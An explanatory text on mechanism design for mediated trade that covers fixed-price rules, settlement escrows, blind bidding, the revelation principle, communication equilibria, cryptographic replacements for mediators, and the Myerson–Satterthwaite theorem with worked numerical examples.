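Parties lie because their reports affect the price, so one remedy is to fix the price in advance. The program announces a price of 1/2 before anyone reports, and the parties trade if the buyer's value is at least 1/2 and the seller's cost is at most 1/2. A buyer with a value of 0.6 gains nothing by claiming 0.55, since the price is the same, and claiming 0.45 can only lose it a deal it wanted. Honesty is best whatever the other side does, which is more than the honesty constraint requires. A party therefore doesn't need to guess the other's plan or know how values are distributed.

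The program uses only whether each number is above or below 1/2, so it misses some gains from trade. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.9 and a seller with a cost of 0.6 do not trade, though they could share a gain of 0.3. Trade happens in a quarter of cases, with an average gain of 1/2, so the expected gain is 1/8, or three quarters of the 1/6 that efficient trade would give. Any other fixed price gives a smaller expected gain.

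Blumrosen and Dobzinski (2018) note in *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that a fixed price is the only rule that involves no lotteries, balances the budget, never makes a party regret taking part, and makes honesty best whatever the other side reports. Intuitively, for honesty to be that safe, the buyer's report must not change the price it pays, and the seller's report must not change the price it receives. With a balanced budget, these are the same price, so neither report can affect it.

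They also show that for any pair of distributions, some fixed price achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, about 63%, of the optimal efficiency. Their measure counts the value of the good to whoever ends up with it, including a seller who keeps it, so it gives higher percentages than a measure of gains from trade alone. In the uniform case, a price of 1/2 achieves 94% of the optimum on their measure but 75% on gains. They prove that there is no comparable guarantee for gains, so for some distributions a fixed price can lose nearly all the possible gains. A price equal to the seller's median cost always secures at least half of the optimal efficiency without any information about the buyer, but someone must still know that median.

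A rule between the midpoint and the fixed price lets one side's report set the price alone. If the price equals the buyer's report, the seller has no reason to lie, because its report decides only whether it accepts. The buyer has a stronger reason to lie than under the midpoint rule, and reports half its value. This is in effect a take-it-or-leave-it offer from the buyer, and the expected gain is again 1/8.

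| Rule (uniform values) | Share of pairs that trade | Expected gain | Value 0.6, cost 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade (benchmark) | 1/2 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | Deal |
| Midpoint, linear equilibrium | 9/32 | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 | No deal |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 = 0.125 | Deal at 0.5 |
| Buyer's report sets the price | 1/4 | 1/8 = 0.125 | No deal |

The midpoint rule does better on average than a fixed price, even though both parties lie under it, because their exaggerated reports still contain information that is not used when the price is fixed.

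### Settlement escrows

Lawyers proposed this kind of confidential mediator long before enclaves existed. *Settlement Escrows* (Miller and Gertner, 1994) proposes that a court clerk accept secret cash offers from both sides of a lawsuit. If the defendant offers at least what the plaintiff demands, the court imposes a settlement at the midpoint between the two. Otherwise the clerk says only that there is no settlement, without revealing whether anyone made an offer.

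In a lawsuit, unlike a house sale, both sides care about the same unknown, the amount a court would award. A plaintiff who openly asks for little suggests that the case is weak, so the defendant offers less. Lawyers therefore avoid being the first to propose a reasonable figure, and the case drags on. Secrecy helps because an offer that fails in the escrow does not show the other side how far the party would have gone.

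In Miller and Gertner's model, only the plaintiff knows the damages, and the defendant is certain to lose at trial. The plaintiff may make an opening demand. If the defendant rejects it, both sides pay a first round of legal costs, and the defendant makes a final offer. If the plaintiff rejects that offer, both pay for a trial. Suppose that damages are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, that the first round costs each side $5,000, and that the trial costs each another $10,000.

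Their equations imply that nobody settles early without an escrow. The defendant eventually offers $10,000, which plaintiffs with damages up to $20,000 accept, and 80% of cases go to trial. In the best equilibrium with an escrow, the defendant submits $25,000, and plaintiffs with damages up to $20,000 submit the same figure and settle at once. The defendant later offers the rest $30,000, which those with damages up to $40,000 accept. Trials fall to 60% of cases, and each side's expected legal costs fall from $13,000 to $10,000.

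A plaintiff with damages of $20,000 has a motive to misrepresent its claim. It gets $25,000 through the escrow, more than the claim is worth, because it could instead stay out, pass for a stronger plaintiff, and collect $30,000 later, less $5,000 in costs. Miller and Gertner say that secrecy reduces this problem but does not end it. A defendant who made a serious offer and hears "no settlement" infers that the plaintiff's case is strong, whereas a defendant who put in nothing infers nothing. Every plaintiff can exploit the first defendant's inference by holding out. As with the midpoint rule in a sale, there are also many equilibria, including one in which neither side uses the escrow.

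Two of Miller and Gertner's practical warnings also apply to enclaves. If the parties know they will get a second try, each makes an aggressive offer in the first and saves the reasonable one, so Miller and Gertner recommend a single attempt unless the parties will learn something new in between. A party that proposes the escrow may also reveal that it has a weak case, so they want courts to provide one by default.

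In *Settlement escrows*, Babcock and Landeo (2004) had laboratory subjects play a pre-trial bargaining game based on this model, with and without the escrow. When one side had private information, the escrow significantly raised the settlement rate, and settlements came to a larger share of the true damages.

### Blind bidding

Commercial services have used similar rules, called blind bidding, for years. Brofman and Burchetta's (2005) patent, *Computerized dispute resolution system and method*, assigned to Cybersettle, describes software that compares the parties' figures in "normal rounds" and, if these fail, in a further "power round" that can produce a binding settlement. Extra rounds encourage the behaviour that Miller and Gertner warn about, because a party that expects a power round has less reason to bid reasonably in the normal rounds.

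Blind bidding can still settle a case in which open offers have stalled. Infolaw's *Smart settlement* describes an English small claim over unpaid training fees. A teacher and the other party had traded offers for more than three months and tried telephone mediation before they settled in February 2019 with a blind-bidding program called Smartsettle ONE. The account comes from the person who set up the session, and one success is little evidence of how often such sessions fail.

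Experimental evidence on automated negotiation of disputes over internet purchases is less favourable. *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?* found that the settlement rule gave subjects an incentive to misrepresent their valuations and did not promote agreement. This need not contradict Babcock and Landeo. A secret escrow removes the penalty for making a reasonable offer openly, which matters most when offers reveal the strength of a case. But a party can still gain by misstating its valuation when the reported valuation sets the price.

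But the misrepresentation was weaker when the threat of disagreement was more credible. The linear equilibrium suggests one reason. If failing to agree costs each side 0.05, perhaps in legal fees, the buyer bargains as if its value were 0.05 higher, and the seller as if its cost were 0.05 lower. After both sides recalculate their best reports, they trade whenever *v* − *c* is at least 0.175, instead of 0.25. The buyer with a value of 0.6 now reports 0.508, the seller with a cost of 0.4 reports 0.492, and they trade at 0.5.

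## Which outcomes any mediator can bring about

The midpoint rule, the fixed price and the settlement escrow all leave some worthwhile deals unmade. An engineer could program an enclave with many other rules, using more rounds, different formulas or language models that negotiate. By the revelation principle, any outcome these rules produce in equilibrium can also be produced by a rule in which each party reports its private value and has no reason to lie, so economists only need to study rules of that kind.

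### Why honest rules are enough

Take any rule, and any equilibrium of it, however much lying it involves. The buyer's plan is to send the message *b*(*v*) when its value is *v*, the seller's plan is to send *s*(*c*) when its cost is *c*, and the rule turns the two messages into an outcome *g*. Now define a new rule that, like the program that shaded the parties' numbers for them, asks for the true numbers and applies the old plans itself:

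*f*(*v*, *c*) = *g*(*b*(*v*), *s*(*c*)).

If both parties report truthfully, the new rule produces the same outcomes as the old one. A buyer with a value of 0.8 that claims 0.6 gets whatever the message *b*(0.6) led to under the old rule. It could have sent that message under the old rule, but its equilibrium plan was to send *b*(0.8), which must have been at least as good for it. So the buyer cannot gain by lying, and the same argument covers the seller. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give essentially this proof for any number of parties.

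If no rule that gives people reason to report honestly can reach an outcome, no other rule can either. This holds whether the messages are a single number, a thousand rounds of haggling between AI agents, silence, or anything else. Myerson and Satterthwaite used this shortcut to prove their theorem on trade.

The proof assumes that the mediator applies *f* exactly as published, which is what an enclave guarantees, so the theorem still applies when the hardware is perfect. The proof also assumes that a party can send any message that a party with a different private value would send, which can fail when evidence exposes some lies. The principle covers only one equilibrium of the new rule, which may have other, worse equilibria, as the midpoint rule does.

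Often the parties must still act after hearing from the mediator. Myerson proved a version of the revelation principle for this case in 1982. The mediator asks each party for a private report and then privately recommends an action to each. Forges et al. (2024) point out that no communication process, however elaborate, does better than the best honest arrangement of this kind.

### The constraints as inequalities

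Let *t* stand for what a party privately knows, such as its value or its cost. Let *U*(*s* | *t*) be the payoff that a party in situation *t* expects if it reports *s*, accepts the outcome, and the others report truthfully. The honesty constraint is

*U*(*t* | *t*) ≥ *U*(*s* | *t*) for every *t* and every *s*.

The midpoint rule violates this constraint for every buyer with a positive value, since reporting two thirds of that value pays better than honesty.

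If *U*₀(*t*) is what the party would get by staying out, the participation constraint is

*U*(*t* | *t*) ≥ *U*₀(*t*) for every *t*.

For the obedience constraint, let *a* be the action that the mediator recommends to the party, *b* the actions of the others, and *u*(*t*, *a*, *b*) the resulting payoff. A party that has reported truthfully must not prefer any other action *a*′:

E[*u*(*t*, *a*, *b*) | *a*] ≥ E[*u*(*t*, *a*′, *b*) | *a*].

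Here E[… | *a*] is the average over what the others might do, given what the party can infer from being recommended *a*.

A rule can satisfy both the honesty constraint and the obedience constraint and still fail, because a party can lie first and then disobey. Suppose a department store has told a mediator which of two towns it will open in, and outsiders think both equally likely. A second business is either a café, which wants to be near the store, or a rival, which wants a town to itself. A rival earns 1 if it opens in the other town, loses 2 if it opens in the same town, and earns 0 if it doesn't open. The mediator tells any business that reports being a café which town the store chose, and advises rivals not to open.

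| What the rival does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Reports truthfully and stays out | 0 |
| Reports truthfully, then opens in a town at random | −0.5 |
| Claims to be a café and opens where the mediator suggests | −2 |
| Claims to be a café and opens in the other town | 1 |

Neither lying nor disobeying pays alone, but together they do. Economists call this a double deviation. To rule it out, honesty and obedience have to be a single constraint:

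*U*(*t* | *t*) ≥ E[*u*(*t*, *δ*(*a*), *b*) | report *s*] for every *s* and every *δ*,

where *δ* is any plan for what to do after each possible recommendation. An outcome that satisfies this is a communication equilibrium. Forges (1986), in *An Approach to Communication Equilibria*, developed the idea by extending the ordinary notion of equilibrium step by step to allow communication before and during a game.

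### What each additional power makes possible

The game of Chicken shows how much each kind of help is worth. Two players simultaneously choose to yield or dare. If both yield, each gets 4. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both dare, each gets 0.

Without communication, the only equilibrium that treats the players alike is for each to dare half the time, which gives each an average payoff of 2.5. If they can talk openly, they can toss a coin to decide who dares, which raises the average to 3.

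A confidential mediator can do better by picking one of three outcomes with equal probability: both yield, only the first player dares, or only the second does. It tells each player only that player's own move. A player told to dare knows that the other will yield, so it has no reason to disobey. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so it expects 2.5 from either move and gains nothing by disobeying. Each player's average payoff is 3⅓, compared with 4 if the mediator could force both to yield. Without that power, the mediator cannot have both yield more than a third of the time, because a player told to yield would then do better by daring.

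The players in Chicken have no private information, so honesty doesn't matter. In general, a mediator's power depends on whether it can make the parties act and whether it already knows the facts they would otherwise have to report.

| Arrangement | Must reports be honest? | Must parties want to comply? | Best equal payoff in Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | No reports | Yes | 2.5 |
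| Open talk | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Mediator that recommends | Yes | Yes | 3⅓ |
| Mediator that enforces | Yes | No | 4 |
| Mediator that recommends and knows the facts | No | Yes | 3⅓ |
| Mediator that enforces and knows the facts | No | No | 4 |

Parties can ignore what they hear, so any outcome possible without communication is still possible when they can talk openly. A mediator can imitate any conversation by collecting the parties' reports and working out what they would have said to each other, so a mediator that makes recommendations can bring about any outcome that talk can. A mediator that can enforce outcomes or knows the facts need not use that power or knowledge, so having it never shrinks the set of possible outcomes.

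Neither a mediator that can enforce but does not know the facts nor one that knows the facts but cannot enforce is better in general. In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, Tian (2026) finds the same for a designer who delegates tasks to an AI agent. Removing the agent's private information does not in general give the designer the ideal result if the agent's actions remain hidden. Controlling the agent's actions is also not enough in general if its information remains private.

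### Where an enclave fits

An enclave that only sends messages is a mediator that recommends, so it can bring about the communication equilibria but no other outcomes. Examples are an enclave that advises two armies to withdraw and one that advises two companies on what to charge.

An enclave that holds both the buyer's money and a digital good is a mediator that can enforce the outcome. The parties cannot disobey once they have sent their reports, so the obedience constraint disappears. The honesty and participation constraints remain, and so does budget balance if nobody subsidises the deal.

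Many proposals fall between these cases because the enclave controls money but not the action that matters. It can attach payments to reports, for example by charging more to a party that claims a high value. To reward or punish an action, it also needs evidence of what the party did. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies a case where such evidence exists. A shopkeeper learns whether a product is defective, then advises a customer whether to buy it. Before the shopkeeper learns this, either side can commit to payments that depend on what the customer does and on the product's condition, which both can verify later. For example, the shopkeeper can promise a refund, or the customer can promise a tip for good advice.

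Even with binding payments, the result depends on who commits first. If the party receiving the advice commits first, there is always an equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff, though there may also be equilibria worse than any without payments. If the adviser commits first, or both commit at once, there may be no equilibrium that achieves the highest total.

### Replacing the mediator with cryptography

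The limits on mediators also apply to protocols that replace them. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin's *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* showed how two players can replace the mediator in games like Chicken, where neither player starts with private information. In Chicken, the players start from a public list of three pairs of moves and need to pick one pair at random so that each learns only their own move.

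1. One player, the preparer, shuffles the list, encrypts every move in it separately, and sends it to the other, the chooser.
2. The chooser picks a pair at random, re-encrypts the preparer's move so that the preparer cannot recognise which pair it came from, and sends it back.
3. The preparer decrypts this move, and then unlocks the chooser's half of every pair, still in shuffled order. The chooser reads the one it picked.

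Each player also proves, without revealing its secrets, that it followed the steps. If one player cheats, the other plays the move that minimizes the cheater's best possible payoff. In Chicken, that move is to dare, which leaves the cheater with at most 1.

Dodis and colleagues prove that players who run a protocol of this kind can achieve any payoffs a mediator can sustain in such games, provided that neither has the computing power to break the encryption. The protocol cannot achieve more than a mediator, because a mediator could simulate the whole exchange of messages privately and tell each player the result.

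A cryptographic protocol that replaces the mediator sometimes achieves less than the mediator would. Such a protocol may rely on players punishing anyone who cheats, but carrying out the punishment can hurt the punisher too, and a player who expects the other to back down may cheat anyway. In *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen prove that for some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without relying on such empty threats.

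*Rational Secure Computation and Ideal Mechanism Design*, by Izmalkov, Micali and Lepinski, covers parties with private information. The players use sealed envelopes and a ballot box that shuffles them. Each player first commits to an input by sealing it. After that, each player has one permitted action at each step, and any other action aborts the game and brings a fine. Players therefore choose only which input to commit to and whether to abort, as they would with a trusted mediator. Every equilibrium of the mediated game has a counterpart in the envelope game with the same payoffs, and vice versa.

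Izmalkov and colleagues note that even with an ideal trusted party, a player may rationally submit a false input to get a better result, and nobody can detect the lie because the inputs are private.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Parties might also do without the mediator by making binding promises that depend on each other's promises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Suppose each player instead submits a program that can read the other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and betrays anything else, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching to a different program. Computer scientists call this a program equilibrium.

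*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) shows which payoffs such commitments can achieve when the parties have private information and commit after learning it. The achievable payoffs are exactly those that meet three conditions. They must be feasible, meaning that some combination of actions produces them, they must satisfy the honesty constraint, and they must give each party at least as much as the others could hold it to if they jointly punished it without knowing its private information. In a sale, the worst one side can do to the other is refuse to trade, so the third condition is the usual participation constraint.

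The honesty constraint remains because a program contains only what its owner put into it. A buyer with a value of 0.8 can submit the program that a buyer with a value of 0.6 would have written. The seller's program cannot tell the two buyers apart, even by reading every line, so it must treat them alike. The commitments remove the obedience constraint because they make the parties' future behaviour certain, but they provide no evidence about the facts on which that behaviour depends.

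*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) removes the honesty constraint by adding verified disclosure, a power distinct from commitment.

### When competitors share secrets through a mediator

The constraints limit what a mediator can do, but they do not show whether it can do anything useful. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, answer that question for a class of games that includes price competition. One motivation for the paper is software such as RealPage's, which combined confidential data from competing American landlords to recommend rents.

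In their main example, *n* firms sell similar products. If a firm charges *p* and its competitors' prices add up to *A*, its profit is

(*p* − *C* − *c*) × (*D* + *d* − *p*/2 + *rA*).

All firms share a unit cost *C* and a level of demand *D*, and *c* and *d* are a firm's own deviations from them. The parameter *r* measures how many customers a firm gains when its competitors raise their prices. Each firm privately knows either its *c* or its *d*, which is independent of the other firms' values. It reports this value to a mediator, receives a private price recommendation, and then sets whatever price it likes.

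A false report affects a firm in two ways. It can change the prices the mediator recommends to competitors and how much the firm learns about those prices from its own recommendation. Since every firm wants its competitors to charge more, the mediator has to compensate firms whose reports lead to lower competing prices. In the basic model, it can do this only by giving these firms more informative recommendations.

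#### Private costs

Dai and Merotto prove that when the firms' secret is their cost, a mediator cannot change the outcome, whatever the distribution of costs. High-cost firms charge more, and each firm raises its price when it expects others to do so. Firms will therefore follow the recommendations only if high-cost firms expect competing prices at least as high as low-cost firms do. But low-cost firms gain most from higher competing prices, since they earn more on each extra customer, so they will report truthfully only if a low-cost report leads to competing prices at least as high as a high-cost report does. Both conditions hold only if every report leads to the same expected competing prices, and then firms learn nothing from the recommendations.

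The result still holds if the mediator can charge or pay firms according to their reports. So an enclave that controls payments but lets firms set their own prices does not help. In the general model, communication is impossible for every distribution exactly when the parties who want to take higher actions benefit less from others' higher actions.

#### Private demand

When a firm's private information is its demand, a firm with high demand both charges more and gains more when its competitors raise their prices, so the two requirements no longer conflict. Whether a mediator can help then depends on the parameter values.

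Suppose there are two firms, with *D* = 100, *C* = 40 and *r* = 1/4. Dai and Merotto let demand vary continuously, but two levels are enough to show how the mediator works, so let *d* be −80 or 80 with equal probability. The mediator asks each firm whether its demand is low or high. If both report low, it tells them so. Otherwise it tells them only that at least one reported high. A firm that reports low thus learns the other's demand, and one that reports high learns nothing.

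| Expected profit | Low-demand firm | High-demand firm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 800 | 20,000 | 10,400 |
| This mediator | 967 | 20,597 | 10,782 |
| Both firms' demand known to both | 828 | 21,308 | 11,068 |

A low-demand firm that claimed high demand would face higher prices from its competitor on average, but it would no longer know which price to expect. It would expect a profit of 923, compared with 967 if it reported truthfully. A high-demand firm that claimed low demand would get only 19,693, even after adjusting its price to its true demand. So both types report truthfully, and both are better off than without the mediator.

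The rule works only because low demand is very low. If *d* were −60 or 60, a low-demand firm would expect to earn 1,827 by being honest and 1,936 by lying. It would then earn more on each customer, so it would gain more from higher competing prices. With continuous demand and the same *D*, *C* and *r*, Dai and Merotto's condition implies that some mediator can help only if the lowest demand is more than 72 below the average of 100.

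Their condition also depends on facts that don't affect how firms set prices. In a second market, where *D* is 90 and *C* is 60, firms charge the same prices as in this one, and a mediator that already knew their demand could bring about the same outcomes. But margins are thinner, so firms gain less from pushing up competing prices, and the threshold falls from 72 to 60. If the lowest demand is 70 below average, a mediator can help in the second market but not in the first.

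#### Public talk and full disclosure

If the firms announced their demand publicly instead, each would hear the other's announcement whatever it said, so a firm would lose no information by lying. In the example with *d* at −80 or 80, a low-demand firm would expect 828 from honest public talk and 1,255 from falsely announcing high demand. Dai and Merotto prove that public talk never works in this market as long as prices stay above cost. The mediator succeeds because it can make what a firm learns depend on what that firm reports, which requires keeping some reports secret from the other firm.

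The same reasoning explains why the mediator cannot match the bottom row of the table. Full disclosure gives the highest joint profit, but it gives every firm the same information regardless of its report, so it cannot reward honesty. The mediator has to withhold some information from firms that report high demand, and those firms then set their prices less accurately. In the example, the mediator achieves 57% of the gain from full disclosure. Some other rule may do better, but Dai and Merotto prove that, in their model, no rule that keeps reports honest can achieve the full gain when sharing information would raise the joint payoff.

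Private costs are such an exception. There, the firms jointly earn the most when they share nothing, so they lose nothing when the mediator fails. But a secret can affect both cost and demand. Higher quality, for instance, attracts customers and is more expensive to produce. With two firms and *r* = 1/4, suppose that a fraction *w* of the effect of quality falls on demand and the rest on cost. If *w* is between 1/11 and 1/3, the firms would gain by agreeing, before they learn their own quality, to share that information. Once they know their quality, however, no mediator can get them to report it truthfully.

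These gains go to the firms, and their customers may be worse off. The results also depend on linear demand and independent secrets, though Dai and Merotto extend the impossibility result to some games with other payoffs.

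## The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem and the size of the loss

When the buyer's value and the seller's cost are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the midpoint rule captures 84% of the gains from efficient trade, and the best fixed price captures 75%. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rule can capture all the gains, in this example or in any other sale that meets the following conditions.

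- One seller owns one indivisible good, and one buyer might want it.
- The seller's cost can lie anywhere in one interval and the buyer's value anywhere in another. Every part of each interval has some probability (formally, a continuous and positive density).
- The cost and the value are independent, so a party's own number tells it nothing about the other side's. Both sides know how likely each number is.
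- The two intervals overlap.
- Payoffs are linear in money. The buyer's payoff is its value times the probability of getting the good, minus what it expects to pay, and the seller's payoff mirrors this. Neither side would pay to avoid risk.
- Each party already knows its private value when it decides whether to take part, and it stays out if it expects a loss.
- No outsider puts in money.

If all of these hold, no rule has an equilibrium in which the parties trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. By the revelation principle, this means that no rule can meet efficient trade, the honesty constraint, the participation constraint and budget balance together, though a rule can meet any three of them.

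The overlap condition excludes cases in which a fixed price would lead to every worthwhile deal. For example, a price of 1 would do so if every buyer valued the good at 1 or more and no seller's cost exceeded 1.

### What honesty costs the mediator

The proof is easiest to follow if we first allow the mediator to lose money. Suppose it lets the parties trade whenever the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's reported cost, then charges the buyer that cost and pays the seller that value.

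Under this rule, neither side can gain by lying, whatever the other reports. A buyer with a value of 0.8 who reports 0.6 still pays 0.3 when the seller's cost is 0.3, because the buyer's report does not affect the price. The lie only makes the buyer miss profitable deals with sellers whose costs are between 0.6 and 0.8. Reporting 0.9 instead adds deals with sellers whose costs are between 0.8 and 0.9, and the buyer loses money on each of them. The same reasoning applies to the seller, with the roles reversed.

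With these payments, the mediator's loss on every trade equals the whole gain from that trade. When the value is 0.8 and the cost is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.8, so the mediator loses 0.5. In the uniform example, efficient trade creates an average gain of 1/6 per pair, so the mediator loses an average of 1/6 per pair. Dütting, Fusco and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Two-Sided Markets with Limited Information*, credit the economist William Vickrey with noticing, two decades before the theorem, that payments of this kind can run a deficit.

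### Why no other payments are cheaper

No other set of payments can make honesty an equilibrium and trade efficient for less. To show this, we can take any rule that achieves both and compare a buyer whose value is 0.6 with one whose value is 0.7.

In the uniform example, the 0.6 buyer gets the good 60% of the time and the 0.7 buyer gets it 70% of the time. If the 0.7 buyer reported 0.6, it would get the same deals for the same payments as the 0.6 buyer, but each deal would be worth 0.1 more to it, so it would expect 0.06 more than the 0.6 buyer does. It will therefore report honestly only if that leaves it at least 0.06 better off than the 0.6 buyer. Likewise, if the 0.6 buyer reported 0.7, it would expect only 0.07 less than the 0.7 buyer, so it will report honestly only if the 0.7 buyer is at most 0.07 better off.

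The difference between the two payoffs thus lies between 0.06 and 0.07, whatever the rule charges. With smaller steps the two limits close in on each other, and the buyer's payoff rises with its value at a rate equal to its probability of trading. Under efficient trade that probability is *v*, so the expected payoff of a buyer with value *v* is

*U*ᵦ(*v*) = *U*ᵦ(0) + *v*²/2.

By the same reasoning, a seller with cost *c* expects

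*U*ₛ(*c*) = *U*ₛ(1) + (1 − *c*)²/2.

Payoff equivalence means that any two honest rules that produce the same trades give each party the same expected payoff, apart from one constant for buyers and one for sellers. The constants are the payoffs of the parties with the least to gain, a buyer who values the good at 0 and a seller whose cost is 1. The participation constraint requires that neither constant be negative.

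The average of *v*²/2 over all buyers is 1/6, and the sellers' average is the same. The two sides together must therefore expect at least 1/3, but their trades create only 1/6, so someone else has to supply the remaining 1/6. The payments described above require exactly this much, which makes theirs the smallest subsidy possible for an efficient and honest rule that people join voluntarily.

In the running example, the subsidy equals the average gains from trade. If the unit is a million dollars, both are $167,000 per pair. The midpoint rule needs no subsidy and gives up only about $26,000 of those gains, so a sponsor would pay more than six times the loss that the subsidy eliminates.

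For other distributions, let *F*ₛ(*t*) be the probability that the seller's cost is at most *t*, and *F*ᵦ(*t*) the probability that the buyer's value is at most *t*. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the smallest sufficient subsidy is

∫ *F*ₛ(*t*) (1 − *F*ᵦ(*t*)) d*t*,

taken from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest possible cost. The product inside the integral is the probability that *t* lies between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. It is positive wherever the two intervals overlap, so the subsidy is positive too, and this proves the theorem.

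The same integral over all *t* gives the total gains from efficient trade. The subsidy therefore equals the total gains when the buyer's value can be as low as the seller's lowest cost and the seller's cost can be as high as the buyer's highest value, as in the running example. Otherwise the subsidy is smaller. For example, if the cost is still uniform between 0 and 1 but the value is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, the gains average 0.52 and the subsidy is 0.27.

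### Where confidentiality enters the proof

The Myerson–Satterthwaite argument needs only two facts about the mediator: a party can send the report that a party with a different private value would send, and it then gets the outcome the rule assigns to that report. Both are true of a perfect enclave. In their account of the revelation principle, Myerson and Satterthwaite have the two sides report "confidentially" to a coordinator who then carries out the rule, so the 1983 theorem already assumes the secrecy and fidelity that enclaves are meant to supply.

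A mediator that leaks cannot do better either, because its leaks are only part of a longer bargaining procedure, and the revelation principle covers that procedure too. The same is true of a second attempt after "no deal". In the uniform example, the two sessions together cannot raise the total gain above the midpoint rule's 9/64.

In a single sale with simultaneous sealed reports, secrecy does not affect how much the parties gain if they never deal with each other or anyone else on the matter again. If the program published both reports after announcing the outcome, the price and the probability of a deal would still depend on the reports in the same way, so each side would shade its report as much as it would if the reports stayed secret. Secrecy matters to traders who will meet again or who would otherwise have to bargain in the open.

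### The best rule without a subsidy

Since efficient trade is impossible, the next question is which trades to give up. The reasoning about payoffs applies to any pattern of trade. Suppose a rule lets buyers with a value of *t* get the good slightly more often. Buyers with higher values could pose as them, so the rule must make those higher-value buyers better off too. In the uniform case, they make up a share 1 − *t* of all buyers.

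It follows that a rule that allows a deal between a buyer with value *v* and a seller with cost *c* must, on average, leave an extra 1 − *v* to buyers and an extra *c* to sellers. The deal creates a gain of *x* = *v* − *c*, and the two extra amounts add up to 1 − *x*. The budget balances only if *x* is at least 1 − *x* when averaged over all the deals that happen, so the average gain must be at least 1/2.

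In the uniform case, the average gap between the buyer's and seller's values when they trade must be at least 1/2. Myerson and Satterthwaite stress that this holds "no matter what the rules of their bargaining game might be", provided that either trader could refuse to take part. Efficient trade fails this condition because its average gap is only 1/3. The average gap is exactly 1/2 under the midpoint rule's linear equilibrium, under a fixed price of 1/2, and when the buyer's report alone sets the price. These three rules differ only in which trades take place.

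A deal with a gap *x* above 1/2 leaves 2*x* − 1 to spare, while a deal with a smaller gap uses up 1 − 2*x*. Deals with smaller gaps use up more and create less value, so the program should admit deals in order of their gaps, largest first, until nothing is left to spare. It therefore trades whenever the gap is at least some cutoff *g*, chosen so that the admitted gaps average 1/2. In the uniform case, the gaps above *g* average (1 + 2*g*)/3, which equals 1/2 when *g* = 1/4.

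The midpoint rule produces exactly these trades in its linear equilibrium. In that equilibrium both parties misreport their values, yet they do as well as they could under any rule that induces honest reports. Myerson and Satterthwaite show this only for the uniform case.

The general rule replaces each party's number with an adjusted one. Writing *f* for the densities, the parties trade when

*v* − *α*(1 − *F*ᵦ(*v*))/*f*ᵦ(*v*) ≥ *c* + *αF*ₛ(*c*)/*f*ₛ(*c*),

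where *α* is a number between 0 and 1. The adjustments reflect the payoffs that the rule must leave to other buyers and sellers. With *α* = 0 trade is efficient, and a larger *α* removes more deals. The best rule uses the value of *α* at which the budget just balances, which is 1/3 in the uniform example. This works whenever the two adjusted numbers rise with *v* and *c* at *α* = 1. Other distributions need a further step that lumps some neighbouring values together.

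*Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives a payment formula that works for every feasible pattern of trade. The buyer always pays exactly what the seller receives, so the mediator does not need to keep any money. The buyer sometimes pays without getting the good, but still gains on average.

#### A mediator that charges for its service

An enclave's operator might prefer a rule that makes money. In the uniform case, a deal in which the buyer's value *v* exceeds the seller's cost *c* by *x* adds at most 2*x* − 1 to the operator's expected profit, after subtracting what it must leave the parties. The most profitable rule therefore allows only deals with a gap of at least 1/2. The operator charges the buyer *c* + 1/2 and pays the seller *v* − 1/2. If the value is 0.9 and the cost is 0.2, the buyer pays 0.7, the seller receives 0.4, and the operator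 keeps 0.3.

Under this rule, 12.5% of pairs trade, compared with 28% under the best feasible rule. The average gain falls to 1/12, half of what efficient trade would yield. The operator takes half of this 1/12, leaving the parties 1/24 between them, less than a third of what they get from the midpoint rule. Attestation would let the parties see the operator's rule before they report, but they would still accept it if they had no other way to trade.

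### How large the loss can be

The 16% loss is specific to the uniform case. In 2026, Liu and colleagues proved that the best feasible rule achieves at least half of the efficient gains for any pair of independent distributions. They also found distributions for which it achieves barely more than half, so the guarantee cannot be improved. Earlier work had placed the worst case between 32% and 74% of the efficient gains.

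To see how the loss arises, suppose that one buyer in ten values the good at 1 and the rest value it at 0.025, while one seller in ten has a cost of 0 and the rest have a cost of 0.975. Every pair should trade except a low-value buyer and a high-cost seller.

| Pair | Probability | Gain | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1, cost 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Value 0.025, cost 0 | 0.09 | 0.025 | 0.00225 |
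| Value 1, cost 0.975 | 0.09 | 0.025 | 0.00225 |

Efficient trade yields an average gain of 0.0145 per pair. If low-value buyers always trade with zero-cost sellers, a buyer with a value of 1 can pose as a low-value buyer and get the good 10% of the time, at a price of at most 0.025. That buyer must therefore expect at least 0.0975 from reporting honestly. Such buyers are a tenth of the total, so they need an average of at least 0.00975 per pair. Zero-cost sellers need the same amount, which brings the total to at least 0.0195, more than the 0.0145 that the trades produce.

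The best rule refuses a third of the small deals, chosen at random. This lowers the payoffs the parties must receive to 0.013, which is exactly what the trades now create, or 90% of the efficient gains. The refused deals would have created little value, but allowing them would make lying too tempting for the rare high-value buyers and zero-cost sellers.

As high-value buyers and zero-cost sellers become rarer and the small gains shrink in proportion, the share falls towards 8/9. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) proves that this is the worst case when each side has only two possible values. If one side has two and the other has many, the worst case is 4/5.

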